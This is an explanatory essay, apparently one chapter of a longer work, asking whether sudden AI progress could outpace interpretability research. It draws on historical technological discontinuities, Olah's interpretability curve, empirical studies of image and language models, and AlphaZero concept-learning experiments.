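AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so the 32% of its trends that had a large, robust one is at best an upper limit for technology in general. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He considered 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the sample, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. He made these judgements quickly, mostly from encyclopedia entries. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study found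 eight technologies on both lists. Sempere thought a big jump plausible in seven of them, but AI Impacts had confirmed only three.

The sample is also small and uneven. Four of the ten events in the table concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace expected that more checking might change the list by one or two events. Only two of the 38 trends concern AI: chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, and errors in an image-recognition contest that AlexNet, a neural network, won in 2012. Neither contains a jump of ten years or more, though the contest had only two years of results before AlexNet.

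How sudden a technological advance looks depends on what people measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power per pound, but not at first in cost. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 an additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 prices, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 an atomic attack was about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths. On that measure, the advantage came over several years. Similarly, the first transatlantic telegraph was faster than a ship only for messages under about 1,400 words, because it took 16 hours to send 98 words.

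Counting smaller and less certain jumps, AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 per trend for product features, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for its other trends. One possible reason is that people work hardest on what they care about most and find the small improvements there early. A score on one AI benchmark is probably more like the size of a ship than the overall value of a technology, so steep rises on single benchmarks should be less surprising than steep rises in AI's overall value.

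Whether a step counts as a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Anyone who believes that AI progress is accelerating should likewise expect larger steps, and will count fewer of them as jumps.

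For interpretability, the biggest problem is that jumps are measured in years of progress, so a ten-year jump is a small change in a slow field and an enormous one in a fast field. If capability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. AI Impacts would not have recorded Claude Opus 4.6 as a jump, because it was only about six months ahead of the seven-month trend, yet six months is half the 12-month lag assumed earlier. A commenter on Sempere's post similarly noted that a secret project that spent ten thousand times as much as the largest known ones would have put AI less than four years ahead of its trend in computing power. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence that researchers will have time to keep up.

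AI Impacts also found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of its 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, it matters more than the jumps, because a faster pace has a more lasting effect on the lag in understanding.

Another commenter objected to the whole exercise because, with enough records, almost any development can be made to look continuous in hindsight. The commenter thought it better to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Engineers inside an AI company, for example, may see a model improve day by day during training, while outside researchers see nothing until its release.

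### The pile and the aeroplane

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear pile and the Wright brothers' aircraft to argue that steady work can produce a sudden result. In both cases the builders changed something gradually until it passed a threshold.

The pile was a stack of graphite bricks, many of them with lumps of uranium inside. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one starting neutron leads to 1/(1−k) neutrons in total. That makes 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k passes 1, the number keeps growing until something stops it.

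Enrico Fermi's team built the pile in Chicago in 1942, one layer at a time. Each layer was much like the last but raised the neutron count more. The team could still predict which layer would make the pile critical. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, they left a piece of indium foil near the centre every night and measured its radioactivity, A, the next morning. They then plotted R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. A rises towards infinity as the pile approaches criticality, so R²/A falls towards zero. It fell in roughly a straight line, which the team extended to find the layer at which it would reach zero.

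On 2 December 1942, with all the neutron absorbers out of Chicago Pile-1, each fission caused an average of about 1.0006 further fissions. Physicists call this number k. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the dangers of AI, recounts that Fermi announced that pulling the control rod out another twelve inches would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. The radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold. If k had been about 0.65% higher, the reaction would have been explosive. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the safe outcome to Fermi's theory, and argue that people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood the pile.

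The official account supports most of this but gives measurement a larger role. Earlier experiments had led the team to underestimate k, and the pile became critical at three quarters of the height predicted by the most cautious estimate. The team noticed because it measured after each small addition. Theory had shown which quantity to plot, and building gradually gave the team time to correct the theory's numbers. AI developers can also increase computing power in small steps, but they have no established equivalent of R²/A to warn them of a threshold several steps ahead.

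*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) attributes the 7,000-year jump in explosive power in the table above to the move from chemical energy to nuclear energy, which is vastly greater, with no source of energy in between. The chain reaction in the pile does not explain the jump, because older explosives also used chain reactions. Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to the change in energy source. The pile is a fair comparison for Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that begins to improve itself, but the record of explosives does not make his idea more likely.

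An aircraft must reach a threshold of lift before it can fly. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but that these were not machines that flew 80% slower. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so at 90% of take-off speed a plane has 81% of the lift it needs and stays on the ground.

After that first flight in 1903, aircraft improved fairly smoothly. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in airspeed records up to 1976, a jump of 19 years. The 351-year jump in Atlantic crossing speed came from a different threshold, having enough range to cross the ocean. The Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it had been able to make the crossing, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early planes flew only hundreds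 of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. When planes could finally fly that far, 16 years of gains in speed entered the record at once.

Someone who had charted the range and speed of aircraft separately could have predicted this. Grace makes the same point about missiles. An unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. This is an argument for tracking the separate skills that a dangerous AI ability would need, as well as the ability itself, though it works only if people know what those skills are.

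AI Impacts did not count cases where a measure rises above zero for the first time, because there is no earlier trend from which to calculate a jump. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defends the exclusion by arguing that an important new ability should also show up in some broader measure, such as the ability to make a profit. That argument is reasonable for economic effects, but less so for changes in how a model computes.

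### A smooth index and a steep benchmark

AI's own record contains both patterns. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. On this measure, AI progress sped up once and has since continued at a roughly constant rate.

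ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, looks very different. It puts models in unfamiliar environments, similar to simple video games, where they have to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The best score was 0.50% in March 2026, 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September, when the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra. For the September score, the foundation used the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) that it uses to compare models on equal terms. With another harness, which included OpenAI's features for managing long contexts, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. Part of a sudden rise can therefore come from the software around a model.

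A score can rise this steeply even if the underlying skill improves at a moderate pace. Suppose a task takes 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61%. This example doesn't describe how ARC Prize calculates its scores, but it shows that a model can score near zero even when its underlying skill is well developed.

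An index stays smooth because different abilities arrive at different times. Suppose an index averages 100 abilities, each of which a model either has or lacks. If models gain one a week, the index rises by one point a week, even though each ability appears overnight. The index would jump only in the case Krakovna and colleagues described, where one missing skill holds back many others. If it held back 30, gaining it would add 30 points at once. The steady rise of the Epoch index suggests that this has not happened recently on a large scale, at least among the abilities its benchmarks test.

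Grace expected narrow trends to average out in this way, but she noticed an exception. A narrow trend can rise smoothly from below and overtake the leading technology, so that the broader trend suddenly steepens. Rockets did this to the altitude record. A new design of AI model could do the same if it improved quickly while it was still worse than the established one. Researchers would have time to study it before it took the lead, but only if someone thought it worth studying while it was behind.

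Neither kind of chart shows how a model computes. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, too little for AI Impacts to count it as a discontinuity. But it learned its own visual features, while the winners of the two previous contests had relied on features that people designed by hand. People therefore knew much less about how AlexNet worked, even though its gain in accuracy was modest.

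### When practice ran ahead of theory

People have often used a technology for a long time before they could explain it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that people still understood little of the theory of steam engines and improved them almost by chance. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850, nearly 140 years after Newcomen's engine.

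In the meantime, engineers compared engines by how much water each could raise with a bushel of coal. From this they could work out what an engine would cost to run, but not how much more efficient engines could become. Carnot showed that the limit on efficiency depends on the temperatures between which an engine works. AI developers, with their benchmarks and performance trends, are in a similar position to those engineers, except that the engineers had decades to get used to each main design.

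Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, are a less comforting case. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911 and had no accepted explanation until 1957. During those 46 years they could measure that temperature for each material they tried, and the record rose slowly. The 1957 theory seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found one at around that limit in a ceramic, an unexpected material. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the following year. At the earlier pace of 0.41 kelvin a year, that step would have taken about 140 years.

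Both the trend and the theory had worked for known materials, and both failed on a new class of material. The same could happen to an interpretability method tested only on ordinary transformers. But physicists discovered the failure with the first measurements, because a critical temperature is easy to check. An explanation of a large model's behaviour is much harder to check, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for longer.

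The theory behind nuclear weapons came only shortly before the weapons themselves. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb, and their knowledge still had gaps after it was built. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* recounts the Castle Bravo test of a thermonuclear bomb, which was three times as powerful as its designers had predicted. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew how one would react but wrongly assumed that the other would not react.

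## 2019: the forecast that models become clearer up to human level and stranger beyond it

Past technologies show how suddenly an invention can improve, but not whether AI models become harder to understand as they improve. In 2019, Chris Olah expected models to become easier to understand until they reached roughly human ability, and harder after that. He led OpenAI's Clarity team at the time and studied the insides of image-recognition models.

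The forecast appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger warned that everything in it was his interpretation of Olah's views. Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views" and gave his colleagues much of the credit for the ideas.

### Olah's curve

Olah liked to present the forecast as a curve that shows how easily people can interpret models of increasing strength. It has four parts:

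- Very simple models are clear. A linear regression might predict a house's price by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another, and anyone can read the two numbers.
- Somewhat stronger models are much less clear, because they rely on confused concepts that don't quite match anything in the world.
- Still stronger models have crisper concepts, and this improvement continues until about human level.
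- Beyond human level, the concepts stay crisp but become more and more alien, so people find the models harder to interpret again.

According to Olah, weaker models have confused concepts because they lack the capacity to express the ones they need. For example, a small image model might be unable to represent a dog's head, so it would rely on a mixture of fur texture and pointed corners. This mixture would often give the right answer, but a person trying to interpret it would not find a concept they could name. A larger model could represent the head itself.

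Confused concepts are hard for people to understand because they have no clear meaning. Alien concepts are also hard to understand, even though their meanings are precise, because people have no existing concepts for them and would have to learn them. A commenter asked Olah where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve. He called his answer wild speculation, but thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack. He added that even ordinary image models have abstractions that people lack at first, and that studying these models had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He expected the falling part of the curve to consist of very useful abstractions that take more and more effort to understand.

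In 2019, Rohin Shah predicted that AI systems would become more interpretable as they became more powerful, because they would use features that people also tend to use. His forecast resembles the rising part of the curve, but his reason differs slightly from Olah's. A model could have plenty of capacity and still divide up the world in a way no person would. Olah's explanation would hold in that case, but Shah's would not.

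One reader found Shah's view persuasive and added that an AI must be able to understand itself to improve itself intelligently, so people might be able to use its descriptions of its own parts. Another doubted that people could absorb new ways of understanding fast enough to keep supervising such a system. This second reader pointed out that nobody has a person check every credit card transaction, because automatic systems are useful precisely when they don't have to wait for people.

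### Why gradual progress matters so much

The curve plots interpretability against capability, not against time. The pace of progress therefore decides how long people have with the clearest models.

Suppose models are clear enough to study well while their capability rises eightfold, or three doublings. That period lasts three years if capability doubles every 12 months, but only one year if it doubles every four months. In the second case, researchers who needed 12 months to understand a model would finish studying the first clear model just as the last one came out. A single eightfold jump could take developers from confused models to alien ones with no clear models in between.

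Hubinger similarly concluded that, if the curve is right, interpretability should be useful up to and including human-level AI, though perhaps not far past it. He thought this would still be valuable if takeoff was continuous. He also suggested that the curve falls only because a human is doing the interpreting, and that it might not fall for a person with AI assistance.

Shah likewise argued that people who understand AI better are more likely to build systems that do what they want, but he expected this view to be much less accurate if takeoff was discontinuous.

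The curve relates how clear models are to their capability alone, so it leaves out changes in how they compute. Models with a new design could follow a different curve.

### The evidence in 2019

Hubinger's post gives one example of models becoming clearer as they get stronger. Olah had found that the image-recognition model InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) was more interpretable than AlexNet, a weaker network from 2012. This comparison covers only two models, which differ in design as well as strength. Researchers had also developed their visualisation tools mainly on GoogLeNet, so it may have looked clearer partly because the tools suited it.

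Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, later reviewed evhub's post and found the evidence weak. Image models appeared to use concepts close to human ones, but researchers mostly could not explain how the networks built them. When a computer searches widely enough for the image that activates a neuron most strongly, it often produces a picture that doesn't look like anything, which suggested to Filan that people had misjudged what the neurons represent. He also argued that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, people easily understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists can't recover all of them from the brain's wiring and chemistry.

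Olah's standard for a full explanation was very high. He thought people could in principle translate a neural network into code they could read, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel. Gabriel Goh, who worked on the same team, said the translation should be able to replace the original network without losing accuracy. Later tests of the curve mostly measure whether people can tell what a single unit or feature responds to, which is a much lower standard.

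### Image models of increasing size

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image models, which ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each model. A unit is either a single neuron or a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image.

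For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images activated it more. Thirty people did this for each unit. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

Participants who saw ordinary photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. The models' accuracy at recognising images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models were no easier to interpret. When the examples were artificial images designed to activate the unit, the more accurate models were harder to interpret.

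The results also count against Shah's explanation. Some of the nine models made more humanlike decisions, which might be a sign that they used more human features, but people did not find their units any easier to understand.

Even 80% overstates how well participants understood the units. The basic test used two new images from the extremes of the unit's responses. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, scores dropped sharply, and with artificial examples they fell almost to chance. Participants could often recognise what activated a unit most strongly, but had little idea how it responded otherwise.

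### Features instead of single units

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested features instead of single units, because a unit often mixes several concepts. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild another model's internal activity by adding together a few entries from a long dictionary. Ideally, each entry is a feature that stands for one concept. Their dictionaries had up to 7,680 entries, of which the autoencoder used 38 at a time.

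Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the 2023 test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images that ranked in the middle, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another because they could sometimes rule out the wrong answer. In the original study, the first model had scored 83% and the second 80%. After Colin and colleagues corrected for the different baselines, the second model was ahead. The small differences between models in the 2023 study are therefore unreliable, but this is not evidence that larger models are clearer.

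In the new test, participants saw examples of what activated a feature and then clicked where they expected to find it in a new image. Other participants described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how closely the descriptions agreed. The researchers used 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the six models had learned from images with category labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from much broader data so that people can adapt them to many tasks.

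| Model | Training | Pointing score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

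All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, but their clicks were least accurate for it and they agreed least about what its features were. A researcher who relied on feeling that they understood a model could easily have picked the wrong one as the clearest.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three visual tasks. But with only six models, a correlation would have to be very strong to reach significance. Five of the models are about the same size, so the study mainly compares training methods. Only the two models trained on labelled images allow a comparison of size, and they give mixed support for Olah's forecast. The larger model did better on pointing and agreement, but its descriptions matched the features no better.

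Two other properties did predict interpretability. People understood features better when the features responded to a small area of an image, and when the model grouped objects into broad categories much as people do. The second result supports the part of Shah's forecast that says models are easier to interpret when they organise the world as people do. But the most capable models were not the ones whose categories were most like people's.

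The researchers suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to a person. This would be an early sign of Olah's alien concepts. There may be a simpler explanation. The foundation models' features tended to spread over large areas and mix an object with its background, which makes them hard to point to even if a person could understand them. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 79.6 on pointing, compared with 71 for DINOv2.

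### What happens to neurons as models grow

Neither of these studies directly tests Olah's explanation. If confused concepts come from a lack of capacity, larger networks should have room to give more concepts their own neuron. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examined this in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion.

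They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. For language models, they ran about 10 million tokens of text through two models and compared every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted a pair as a match if each neuron was the other's closest counterpart. Untrained networks produced very few matches, so the matches reflect something the models learned.

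The number of matched neurons grew with the total number of neurons, N, according to a power law:

matched neurons = c·N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a 50-fold increase. If α is 0.6, the number of matched neurons grows about tenfold, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, and more of them responded to a single recognisable concept, while the rest still responded to a mix of concepts.

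Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for space. The features that most improve a model's predictions get neurons largely to themselves, while less important ones share. As the network grows, more features get their own neurons, but the network also starts to represent many new features that have to share. Olah's explanation seems right for the most useful features, but the whole model would become clearer only if capacity grew faster than the number of features competing for it, and the researchers assume it doesn't.

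This could also explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement in image models. They chose units at random, and a random unit in a larger model is less likely to be one of the clear ones, so the clear units can become clearer while the average stays the same.

### Training a model to be readable

These studies examined models whose developers were not trying to make them interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when interpretability is part of training from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at Guide Labs, which offers the resulting model, Steerling-8B, to users.

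The researchers first built a library of 33,732 concepts. A language model attached descriptive tags to millions of passages, and a computer grouped similar tags. The researchers then trained a smaller model to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

They also added a concept module just before the model's output, which splits the final hidden state into three parts. One consists of known concepts from the library. Another consists of unknown concepts that the model develops for itself, and the last is a remainder that neither set captures. Because these parts add up, so do their effects on the score for each possible next token:

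score = contribution of known concepts + contribution of unknown concepts + remainder

A user can therefore see how much a concept such as "state elections" raised the score of a particular word. The model is trained to predict text, identify the labelled concepts, and keep the known and unknown parts separate.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases, partly because the library stays the same size. The module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only about 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one.

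All four measures of interpretability improved with computing power. Larger training runs produced models that identified concepts more accurately and separated known concepts from unknown ones more cleanly. The concept module also accounted for more of each prediction, and each known concept became more closely linked to words that fit its label. The training directly rewarded every improvement except the last, which depended mostly on the amount of training data. Identifying and separating concepts depended mostly on model size.

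The results are encouraging but limited. In Steerling-8B, the concept module accounted for 87.6% of the prediction scores before the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. That figure does not measure how much of a prediction people can understand, because it combines known and unknown concepts, and the unknown ones outnumber the known three to one. The rating of 3.77 out of 5 for how well concepts matched their words came from a language model.

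More training did not always help either. The overlap between known and unknown concepts rose sharply late in Steerling-8B's main training run. The researchers brought it down, but it nearly doubled when they trained the model to follow instructions. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

Steerling-8B's benchmark scores also don't clearly show how much capability is lost by making a model interpretable. It averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about a tenth below the average of six similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But after instruction training, it averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged about 45. Differences in computing power and training data could explain much of the shortfall.

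### Which parts of the curve have support

The Steerling results are compatible with the studies of image models. Olah expected clearer concepts to appear as a by-product of capability, whereas Madsen and colleagues rewarded their models for using concepts people had names for. Their results suggest that developers can make a model clearer as it grows, but they don't suggest that it will become clearer by itself.

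Language may also be easier to interpret than images, because people wrote the text that language models learn from and many of its patterns already have names. A model that learns from images alone won't necessarily divide them into categories that match human words. Named categories may also have helped the labelled-image models in Colin and colleagues' study, because those models learned to sort images into named categories and the test used images from such categories.

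Colin and colleagues' results also depend partly on how well their sparse autoencoders worked. If a foundation model represents more concepts than a model trained on labelled images, a dictionary of the same size may have to merge several concepts into one entry. People would then find the entries confusing even if the underlying concepts were clear.

In ordinary models, researchers have so far tested only the predicted rise in clarity. They have found no general rise as image models get larger or more accurate. As image and language models grow, more neurons become clearer, but these make up a smaller share of the total.

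None of these studies shows whether interpretability peaks at human level or falls beyond it. Finding out would require comparable models below and above human level, and a way to tell alien concepts from confused ones. Steerling's design might help, because its library contains only concepts that people already have. An alien concept would have to appear among the unknown concepts or in the remainder. If those parts accounted for more of the model's output as models passed human level, that would be a warning sign, though confused concepts could end up there too.

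A more direct test is whether people can learn an unfamiliar concept and use it. Chess programs suit this test because they are far stronger than any human player, and people can check whether a new idea improves their own play.

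## 2017 to 2026: whether people can learn the concepts of stronger systems

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi far better than any person. It started with only the rules of each game and learned by playing against itself, without any data from human games. If AI systems pick up human concepts only from human data, AlphaZero should have very few of them.

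AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. The search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, the network trains on the search's results, which in turn improves the search.

### Human chess inside AlphaZero

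In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested AlphaZero's neural network for human concepts. They treated a concept as any formula that turns a position into a number. For example, one formula gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while another measures mobility, or how freely the pieces can move. They took many of the formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more.

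For each concept they trained a probe, which estimates the concept's value from the network's internal activity:

estimate = w·z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 numbers at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers kept the probe simple by pushing most of the weights towards zero, because a powerful probe might compute the concept itself, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions and scored them on about 30,000 others. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing.

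They repeated this for all 20 layers and at many points in a training run of a million steps. They also tried the probes on the raw position and on an untrained network. Many concepts scored low in both cases and much higher later in training, so the network must have learned something related to those concepts.

For many concepts, scores stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly. Early in training, the network's predictions depended mainly on material (which pieces each side has). King safety and mobility became important later. By step 128,000, the values it implicitly gave the pieces were close to those in chess books. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75 in the middle layers from step 64,000 onwards.

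Two results look more like the falling part of Olah's curve, where concepts become alien. As AlphaZero got stronger, its internal activity first matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely, then less closely. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers after step 100,000. But a strong player can disagree with Stockfish's formulas and still use familiar ideas. Among the positions where the probe and Stockfish disagreed most, for example, the probe was more favourable to White in 12, and in all of these White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because another part of the program calculates exchanges, but AlphaZero's network has to allow for it.

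The probes show that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses that information, and a probe may have found something that merely tends to accompany the concept. To check whether the network uses it, researchers could alter the internal activity and watch the effect, as Anthropic did with Texas and California, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this could push the network into states it never normally enters. A low score doesn't prove that a concept is absent, because the network may store it in a form too complicated for a simple probe. The test positions all came from human games, so the probes reveal little about positions that people rarely reach.

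A probe can find only concepts that people already have. Probe scores typically stopped rising about halfway through the network. The later layers may be choosing a move or computing something that the tested concepts don't cover. When McGrath and colleagues split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

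*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from a different model, a transformer that reaches grandmaster level without search. It argues that the model's thinking becomes more alien as it becomes more capable. Probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, were about 85% accurate in early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. However, this comparison is between layers of one model, not between weaker and stronger models. Late layers may no longer represent control of the centre because earlier layers have already used that information to choose a move. The changes during AlphaZero's training are better evidence about the effect of capability, and they are more mixed.

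The same researchers also used positions from Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the starting pieces and makes memorised openings useless. Their most accurate type of probe, trained on standard chess, was 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on these positions. So part of what looked like a general concept depended on familiar positions.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

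"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" started with chess positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 61% against the other. Choosing the right move in such a position probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's activity that was at least as strong in the preferred line at every step:

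v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the same for a rejected line. Many directions can satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave out irrelevant details. If the plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidate concepts, but many of them were already familiar to chess players or useful in only one position. To filter them, the researchers tried teaching each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. Versions trained on examples of one concept improved faster than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's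 games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The next filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from the network's activity patterns on human games, and again from its patterns on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

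Each grandmaster studied three or four of the remaining concepts. They first tried puzzles based on those concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
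| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them in this kind of position seems to be new.

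The results are encouraging, but four players is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than any particular concept. The researchers could have checked this by having some grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made that comparison only with the student networks.

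The players also learned to use the concepts without being able to state them. The researchers admit that it is hard to say exactly what the two puzzles they discuss in detail have in common. This falls short of what interpretability aims for, because a grandmaster who often finds AlphaZero's move can predict the program better but still may not know why it chose that move.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

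Go players have been learning from stronger programs on a much larger scale, mostly by studying their moves rather than their networks. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its now-famous 37th move in the second game. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a later version in 2017. He said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, beat that version 89–11.

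*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and notes that no person has passed 3,900. With that gap, the Elo formula predicts that the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

Human play improved soon after strong Go programs became freely available. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in under two years, about two points above its earlier level. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

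Shin and colleagues found evidence that the Go programs caused this improvement. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The grandmaster study had no such comparison group. Shin and colleagues also found that players who made more novel moves tended to make better ones. These players may have been developing new ideas, or they may have been memorising the programs' moves, which would also look novel.

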